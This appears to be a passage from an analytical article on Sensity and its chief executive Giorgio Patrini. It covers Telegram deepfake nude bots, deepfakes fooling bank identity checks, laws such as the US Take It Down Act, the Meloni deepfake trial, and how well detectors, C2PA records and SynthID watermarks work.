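Before publishing its report, Sensity gave its evidence to Telegram, to law enforcement agencies including the FBI, and to VK, a Russian social network where the team had found over 380 pages devoted to explicit deepfakes. Neither Telegram nor VK had replied by the time the report came out. Patrini pointed out to BuzzFeed News that the bots broke Telegram's terms of service, and he told MIT Technology Review that he had seen no "tangible effect on these communities" since alerting the authorities. VK later told the magazine that it blocks such communities and would check again. According to an update to the summary of Sensity's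 *Automating Image Abuse* on Patrini's website, the Italian data-protection authority opened an investigation into Telegram.

Patrini generalized from this kind of response, telling Tech Brew that most platforms and messaging companies would not develop the security they needed against deepfakes because "It's not their business, at the end of the day." He was similarly pessimistic about pornography sites. InsideHook quotes him telling WIRED in 2020 that nothing would happen "until there is a strong reason for them" to filter deepfakes. Patrini was selling the security he expected platforms not to build, so his forecast also served as a sales pitch, though it can still be checked against what the platforms did.

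By 2026 several of the largest technology companies had built detectors. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, reviewed tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and Nvidia. The first four look for invisible watermarks or attached records, and each recognizes only files made or edited with its own company's AI tools. Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some images generated by Meta's own AI after they were cropped. Nvidia's detector analyses the video itself and should work on output from many generators, but Nvidia sells it to broadcasters and moderators and doesn't run a social network.

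Taken literally, Patrini's forecast has therefore been inaccurate for the biggest companies. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that Facebook and Google had begun to invest in detection. He was more accurate about what these companies would take on. Google, Meta and TikTok now make generators as well as host content, and their public detectors mostly check for marks left by their own tools, which a picture from a copy of DeepNude doesn't carry.

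Telegram lacked a reason to act on what it had been told, and its failure had little to do with detection. Sensity had found the bot by searching public channels for keywords, and Telegram could have done the same. The operators advertised what the bot did, so anyone could tell that the channels broke the rules without analysing any images.

The business kept growing. By October 2024, millions of people were using such bots, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024). That figure isn't directly comparable with Sensity's from 2020, which covered a single bot whose seven channels had about 100,000 members in total, many probably counted more than once. The research group AI Forensics later analyzed nearly 2.8 million messages in 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes,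 and automated archives* reports that undressing bots were among the services members most wanted.

### Faces as proof of identity

Banks and other companies often let new customers prove who they are with a phone camera. The customer photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. An active check requires the customer to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyses the footage.

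In 2022 Sensity tested whether deepfakes could get past products from ten of the most widely used vendors. Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat* gives the results:

| Type of product | Tested | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Active liveness check | 5 | 5 |
| Passive liveness check | 5 | 4 |
| Matching a face to an identity document | 5 | 5 |
| Complete identity-check system | 4 | 4 |

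Sensity sold identity checks itself, so it was testing its competitors. It didn't name them, which protected them from copycat attacks but kept outsiders from repeating the tests and banks from learning whether their own suppliers had failed. The samples were also small. Even if only 55% of all active checks could be fooled, five chosen at random would all fail about one time in twenty. And the results only count how many products were fooled, so they don't show whether an attacker would succeed every time or once in fifty tries.

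Even so, the vendors could easily have disputed a false result, and by Patrini's account they mostly didn't. He wrote to Biometric Update that Sensity had warned them several months before publication and that they had "downplayed or sometimes entirely dismissed" the findings. He wrote that they usually argued their clients wouldn't be interested in a fix, rather than denying that the weakness existed. Patrini is the only source for this. If he was right, the vendors had the same problem as the platforms, because much of the harm fell on people who weren't their customers, such as someone whose face a fraudster used to open an account.

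Patrini also reported fast growth in such attacks, particularly among Sensity's clients in Latin America. Biometric Update noted that the study did not establish how common the attacks were or how easily criminals could carry them out on a large scale. The tests are good evidence that leading products had a serious weakness in 2022, but they can't show how well products sold in 2026 would perform.

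### Takedowns and liability

A person who found a fake of herself in 2020 could ask the site to remove it, or pay a company such as Sensity to arrange the takedown. In the United States, such requests often had little legal force because Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Fortune (2019), intellectual property is an exception, so a site must remove material when a copyright owner sends a notice, though the operator can file an objection and restore it.

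Copyright fits deepfakes badly because the exception protects whoever made the original material, who may not be the person in it. A woman whose photo is fed into an undressing bot may own the copyright if she took the photo herself, but if a friend took it, the friend probably does. In a face-swapped pornographic film, most of the footage belongs to the studio.

Patrini told Tech Brew that "more legislation could help," without specifying what kind. At the time, most countries relied on general privacy or harassment laws. Virginia had criminalized distributing pornographic deepfakes without consent. According to ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women*, California was the only state that explicitly let victims seek damages from the creators.

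The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. As chronicallyonlinemag explains in *Artificial Exploitation*, it also requires public websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The law gives platforms the "strong reason" that Patrini had found missing, but only after someone complains.

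Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had examined the Gabon video and now works at Berkeley, helped with early versions of the act. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he calls the final version "a terrible law". He argues that two days is far too long because most of the damage happens almost at once. Victims still have to find the images themselves. The act doesn't penalize false reports, so people could use it to suppress legitimate material. It also doesn't hold the makers of undressing apps accountable.

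Farid also doubts that platforms can keep up by recognizing images they have already removed. He helped build PhotoDNA, which compares digital fingerprints of files to find known pictures of child sexual abuse. It works fairly well because the same pictures circulate for years, but someone with a generator can make a hundred new ones in 30 seconds. SWGfL, a British charity, wants the law to require platforms to join StopNCII, a similar matching service for intimate images. Matching could still stop a particular picture from spreading through a school, which may be what a victim cares about most.

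Farid would rather make companies liable for products that they knew, or should have known, would cause harm. He argues that Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company whose own software generates the image, because the image isn't a user's content. He also wants pressure on the businesses that make abuse profitable, namely a few dozen hosting companies, the Apple and Google app stores, and payment firms such as Visa and PayPal. (Farid's company, GetReal, sells deepfake detection, so he too stands to gain if other companies have to take deepfakes more seriously.)

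Liability fits the problems Patrini described better than his own remarks about legislation do. If companies ignore misuse because it costs them nothing, liability would give them a financial reason to address it. Sensity's warnings would also matter under Farid's standard, since an identity-check vendor that had received one could no longer claim ignorance. The standard is harder to apply to general-purpose research. DeepNude's later versions used pix2pix, a general method for turning one kind of image into another, and it would be hard to justify blaming the method's inventors for an undressing app.

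Lawsuits also need a defendant, and ASIS International reports that the person who ran the 2020 bot was known only as "P". Hosts and payment firms are easier to identify, but pressure must be applied to several of them at once. Tom Jarvis of the Centre for Information Resilience, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, found that backup websites, alternative payment routes and outside companies that generate the images can keep the business going after a bot disappears. If many bots buy their images from the same few suppliers, cutting off those suppliers should achieve more than removing the bots one at a time.

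### The people in the pictures

Only someone who knows that an image exists can ask for its removal. Sensity's researchers could identify only a handful of the women in the Telegram pictures, and none answered when the team tried to contact them. Patrini told BuzzFeed News that he struggled to believe any private citizens were aware of the threat. People seldom pay a company to look for something they have never heard of, so monitoring doesn't solve this problem.

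In the same interview, Patrini said that sharing pictures without thinking about who could see them "opens the possibility of you being attacked". But he had also said that one Facebook profile picture was enough for an attack, and some of the photos in the channels seemed to come from private messages. To protect herself this way, a woman would have to keep every picture of herself away from everyone she knew, which is too much to ask.

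In 2020, Patrini believed people were using the bot's pictures for blackmail, but he had no direct evidence of it. Jarvis reports that five years later, someone tried to extort money from a British secondary school with AI-generated abuse images of its pupils.

Italy has concentrated on the people who spread deepfakes. According to Creatori di Futuro, Law 132 of 2025 made spreading manipulated content without consent a specific offence, with a sentence of one to five years. It adds that a trial would come far too late to undo the damage from a fake released just before an election. The Italian authorities have also acted against services. Il Messaggero's *Deepfake sessuali e intelligenza artificiale* reports that police blocked a platform for sexual deepfakes after an investigation that began in October 2025. That December the data-protection authority, Garante Privacy (2025), said an inquiry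 had found many services that let users exploit other people's voices or images.

The best-known Italian case predates the new offence. In 2020 somebody put the face of Giorgia Meloni, then a member of parliament and now prime minister, into pornographic videos on an American site. According to ANSA (2024), the videos stayed up for several months and drew millions of views. Police traced the videos through an IP address and a username to a father and son in Sardinia. The father accepted probation and avoided a trial. The son is on trial for defamation, and prosecutors asked for a two-month sentence on 4 December 2026, according to *Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni* (Caputo, 2026). Meloni is seeking €150,000 in damages, which she intends to donate to efforts to combat violence against women. The judge will give a verdict in January 2027.

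## 2023 to 2026: Detectors, watermarks and provenance records tested

Sensity still presented Patrini as its chief executive in July 2026. A business directory profile, The Org's *Giorgio Patrini*, lists him as co-founder of another company, Mystral.ai, from March 2023 and describes his job at Sensity in the past tense. But its heading still calls him Sensity's chief executive, so the profile is weak evidence that he left. He may have left for a while, or worked at both companies.

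According to Biometric Update's *Sensity AI gets EIC funding for forensics-focused deepfake detection models*, the July announcement was that Sensity will receive €4.9 million, including a €2.5 million grant, from the European Innovation Council, an EU programme for start-ups. Patrini said in the announcement that 75% of all businesses had experienced deepfake fraud in 2025. He gave no source, and the figure is hard to believe, since most businesses are very small. He also called for detectors whose "forensic validity" police and intelligence services could trust. That is a higher standard than he set in 2018, when he called detectors only a first step.

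### How detectors age

Patrini's 2018 essay warned that a detector stops working as forgeries improve unless someone retrains it. Sensity now makes the same point about its competitors. In the full announcement, which Simplify's *Sensity* reproduces, the company argues that every detection platform on the market loses accuracy on fakes from generators missing from its training data. It blames the usual training method. A network trained only to sort files into real and fake can score well by learning the quirks of the generators it has seen. The next generator may lack those quirks, in which case someone has to collect new examples and retrain the network.

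Sensity has a product to sell, but independent researchers have found much the same thing. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected files that circulated in 2024, from social media and from people who submitted suspicious material to a detection website. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. They ran leading open-source detectors on it and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older academic benchmarks.

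Ageing explains only part of that drop. Files from social media also differ from laboratory files in compression, length and language, and a detector that had never seen such material might have failed on it in any year. But detectors that the team fine-tuned on part of the new collection did better than the originals, as Patrini would have expected. Commercial detectors beat the open ones, but none matched human forensic analysts.

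The comparison with analysts has a weakness that any benchmark built from files in real circulation would share. These files come without labels, so people have to decide which ones are fake. If a forgery deceives them, they label it genuine, and a detector that correctly flags it is marked wrong.

Sensity says it can avoid constant retraining by having its models learn general forensic patterns first and only then learn to tell generators apart. The company still calls detection an arms race but says this approach significantly "closes the gap" with new generators. If it works, it would weaken the business case for watching forgers. In the earlier example, a detector caught 95% of fakes from known tools and 50% from new ones, so each ten points of coverage gained by tracking tools added 4.5 points of recall. If the detector caught 85% of fakes from new tools, the same tracking would add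 only one point.

The funding announcement gives no results that would test the claim, such as recall on each of several generators left out of training. Sensity reports only a single figure, 98% accuracy on images, video and audio. Its web page *Forensic Deepfake Detection* says this figure is for "public datasets", a qualification the announcement omits. Chandra and colleagues found that detectors look much better on this kind of test than they are.

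Even if the detector really were 98% accurate, it would raise many false alarms in the use that Sensity recommends. The website describes forensic laboratories that automatically screen every file they extract from a device. If a seized phone held 20,000 pictures, 20 of them fake, a detector that correctly classified 98% of the fakes and 98% of the genuine pictures would catch 19 or 20 fakes but also flag about 400 genuine pictures. Fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct. The detector would still help an analyst, who could look through about 420 pictures instead of 20,000, but a prosecutor couldn't present one of those alarms in court as 98% certain.

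### Signed histories and hidden marks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains C2PA, a standard that is a successor to the camera signature Patrini described in 2018. A C2PA file carries a provenance record of how the content was captured, generated or edited, and a signature that covers both the record and the content.

C2PA allows more kinds of signers than Patrini's 2018 scheme, in which only cameras signed files and a signature meant that a camera had recorded the scene. Under C2PA, an image generator can also sign, and its record will identify the picture as synthetic. A publisher can attach a record to an old file. A valid record therefore shows who vouches for the file's history, and the reader has to decide whether to believe them. Microsoft's January 2026 study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, warns that validated provenance does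 not prove that the content is true.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, consists of slight changes that the generator makes to the picture or sound, which people don't notice but Google's software can find. It carries much less information than a C2PA record, but it can survive when the record is lost because it is part of the content itself.

| | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
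| If a check finds it | The signer vouches for the stated history, and the file hasn't changed since | A participating company's AI tool probably made or edited the content |
| If a check doesn't find it | The file may be real or fake | The file may be real or fake |
| After a harmless edit | Survives if the editing software supports the standard | Often survives |

In 2018, Patrini called harmless edits an open problem. C2PA can handle them, since a photo editor that supports the standard can sign a new record saying that someone cropped the picture. Much other software doesn't do this. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploading, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format as ordinary ways to lose the record. For pictures that people pass around on messaging apps, a watermark answers Patrini's objection better.

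His worry about keys has held up better. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had put valid signatures on forged images. Microsoft's study concludes that nobody can have high confidence in a record signed by a conventional offline camera, because the camera's owner controls the device that holds the key. The proposed remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip where the camera's other software can't read or misuse the key. Since version 2.3, C2PA has also issued certificates that show how secure the signing device is. This is an improvement because it makes Patrini's assumption about trustworthy hardware visible to anyone checking the file, although they still have to rely on that assumption.

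Neither system solves the problem of unsigned files. How much a missing watermark reveals depends on how many fakes have one. Let $\pi$ be the share of fakes among the files someone is checking, and let $c$ be the share of those fakes that still carry a watermark the checker can find. If genuine files never carry one, the probability that an unmarked file is fake is

$$\frac{\pi(1-c)}{1-\pi c}.$$

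If half of all files are fake and half of the fakes carry a watermark, an unmarked file has a 33% chance of being fake. If 90% of the fakes carry one, the chance drops to 9%, and a missing watermark becomes useful evidence that a file is real. But the share of fakes with watermarks varies by type. Someone forging a president's speech will pick a generator that adds no watermark, so the share is close to zero for such videos and the chance that an unmarked one is fake stays near 50%. A viewer who has learned from everyday pictures that unmarked files are probably real will misjudge these videos.

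A missing camera signature causes the opposite problem. If 90% of genuine recordings carried a signature and no fakes did, an unsigned file from the same even mixture would be fake about 91% of the time. People would have good reason to distrust it, which would harm the owners of genuine unsigned recordings, some of whom will have had sound reasons not to sign. Fortune points out that C2PA records can contain the time, the place and links to a person's identity, and that people who opt out may have their content marked as less trustworthy. A witness who films soldiers might not want to publish those details. Guilty people, whom Patrini expected to dismiss true recordings as fakes, would have a new argument against every recording without a signature.

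### Which combinations hold up

Microsoft's researchers examined signed records, hidden watermarks and fingerprints for images, audio and video. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content and stored in a database, so that similar copies can be matched to it later. The researchers considered how an attacker might interfere at each stage, from a file's capture through editing and distribution to the final check.

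The researchers found two routes to what they call high-confidence validation. In the simpler one, the C2PA record is still attached and its signature is valid. In the other, the record has been lost but the watermark contains an identifier. The checker uses the identifier to fetch a stored copy of the record, then verifies the signature on that copy. Both routes require that whoever made the record signed it in a secure environment. Fingerprints didn't qualify, and a fingerprint database large enough for the whole internet would be expensive, but the researchers still recommend fingerprints to investigators who examine important files by hand.

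The study also covers "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, someone might use an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky in a genuine news photograph, and the tool truthfully records the edit. If a social network reduces that record to a label reading "AI", people will dismiss the photograph, although everything that matters in it is real. No one has broken a signature or forged a watermark. The researchers therefore want sites to show which part of a picture changed, and to show the public only high-confidence results, with weaker signals going to forensic investigators.

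Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, which makes the doubts in the study about ordinary cameras more credible. The study is less favorable to companies like Sensity, because it treats detectors as a complement to records and watermarks and ranks them after both. Patrini put detectors first in 2018 because almost no files carried a signature. Both orders make sense for their time, and his still applies where most files are unmarked.

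OpenAI adopted a combination of this kind on 19 May 2026. It had attached C2PA records to its images since 2024 and now added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its developer interface. It also released a preview of a public tool that looks for both marks. Audio followed on 31 July. OpenAI had tested a detector for its own images in 2024, but the new tool relies on the marks. If it finds neither, it does not report whether the image came from OpenAI.

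The combination is a little weaker than the one Microsoft's researchers favour. OpenAI describes the watermark as a signal that remains when the record is gone and doesn't mention using it to recover the record. Someone who checks a screenshot can learn that the picture came from OpenAI's tools but not how its maker edited it.

Public checking tools carry a risk because attackers can probe them, just as forgers can probe detectors. Microsoft's researchers advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before they open a watermark checker to the public. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe any such safeguards. Keeping a checker private also has a drawback, because newsrooms can't use a watermark that only its maker can read.

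The more serious limit is that many image generators come from developers with little reason to join C2PA, although it had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. OpenAI's marks don't cover the images those generators produce. The undressing apps of 2019 and 2020 even charged customers to remove the watermark.

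Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, and the duty was due to apply from August 2026. A study published by the European Commission (2026) in May reviews signed records, watermarks and fingerprints as ways to comply with the requirement for images and video. On 5 October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, which it said was to comply with the act. Microsoft's researchers found that watermarks in text are often too fragile to detect reliably, especially in short passages.

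The law should raise $c$ in the formula for the pictures that most people make with well-known services. This would be useful because platforms could label much ordinary synthetic media without a detector. The law will do much less about people who run freely available models at home, which is the kind of abuser Sensity found.

### Evidence for a court

Sensity responded to OpenAI's announcement within about a week. StreamingMeme's *Sensity says watermarks won’t stop AI deepfakes for police* (2026) summarises the company's argument that watermarks and provenance records depend on voluntary participation, that ordinary uploads can damage the records, and that malicious users can remove the marks or choose a generator that adds none. Sensity accepts that marks are useful for sorting files quickly, but argues that police preparing evidence for court also need specialist forensic tools and a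 chain of custody, meaning a log of everyone who has handled the evidence.

The company's position also advertises its products, because Sensity sells forensic tools to the police and promises "court-ready" reports. Most of it is still right. OpenAI concedes that provenance records get lost and that a missing mark is inconclusive. Calling the marks voluntary is less accurate now that the EU requires providers to include them, although criminals can still use tools that don't comply.

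The argument is weaker when a file carries a valid signature, which by Patrini's 2018 reasoning is close to proof if the key is safe. A valid signature from a camera with a secure enclave should count for more in court than a detector's score. A forensic examiner would then have narrower questions to answer, such as whether the camera was filming a screen. Sensity's case for its own tools is strongest for unsigned recordings, which make up most evidence today.

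Detectors are also better suited to courts than to social media, which follows from Patrini's picture of an arms race. On a live video call, the forger can use a tool released that morning, and the detector has to cope with it. Once a recording is in evidence, the forger can't improve it, and the examiner may not see it until years later. Such delays are miserable for victims, but they give researchers time to study the tool that made the recording and train detectors on its output. The fake videos of Giorgia Meloni, for example, date from 2020, and the case was still in court in December 2026.
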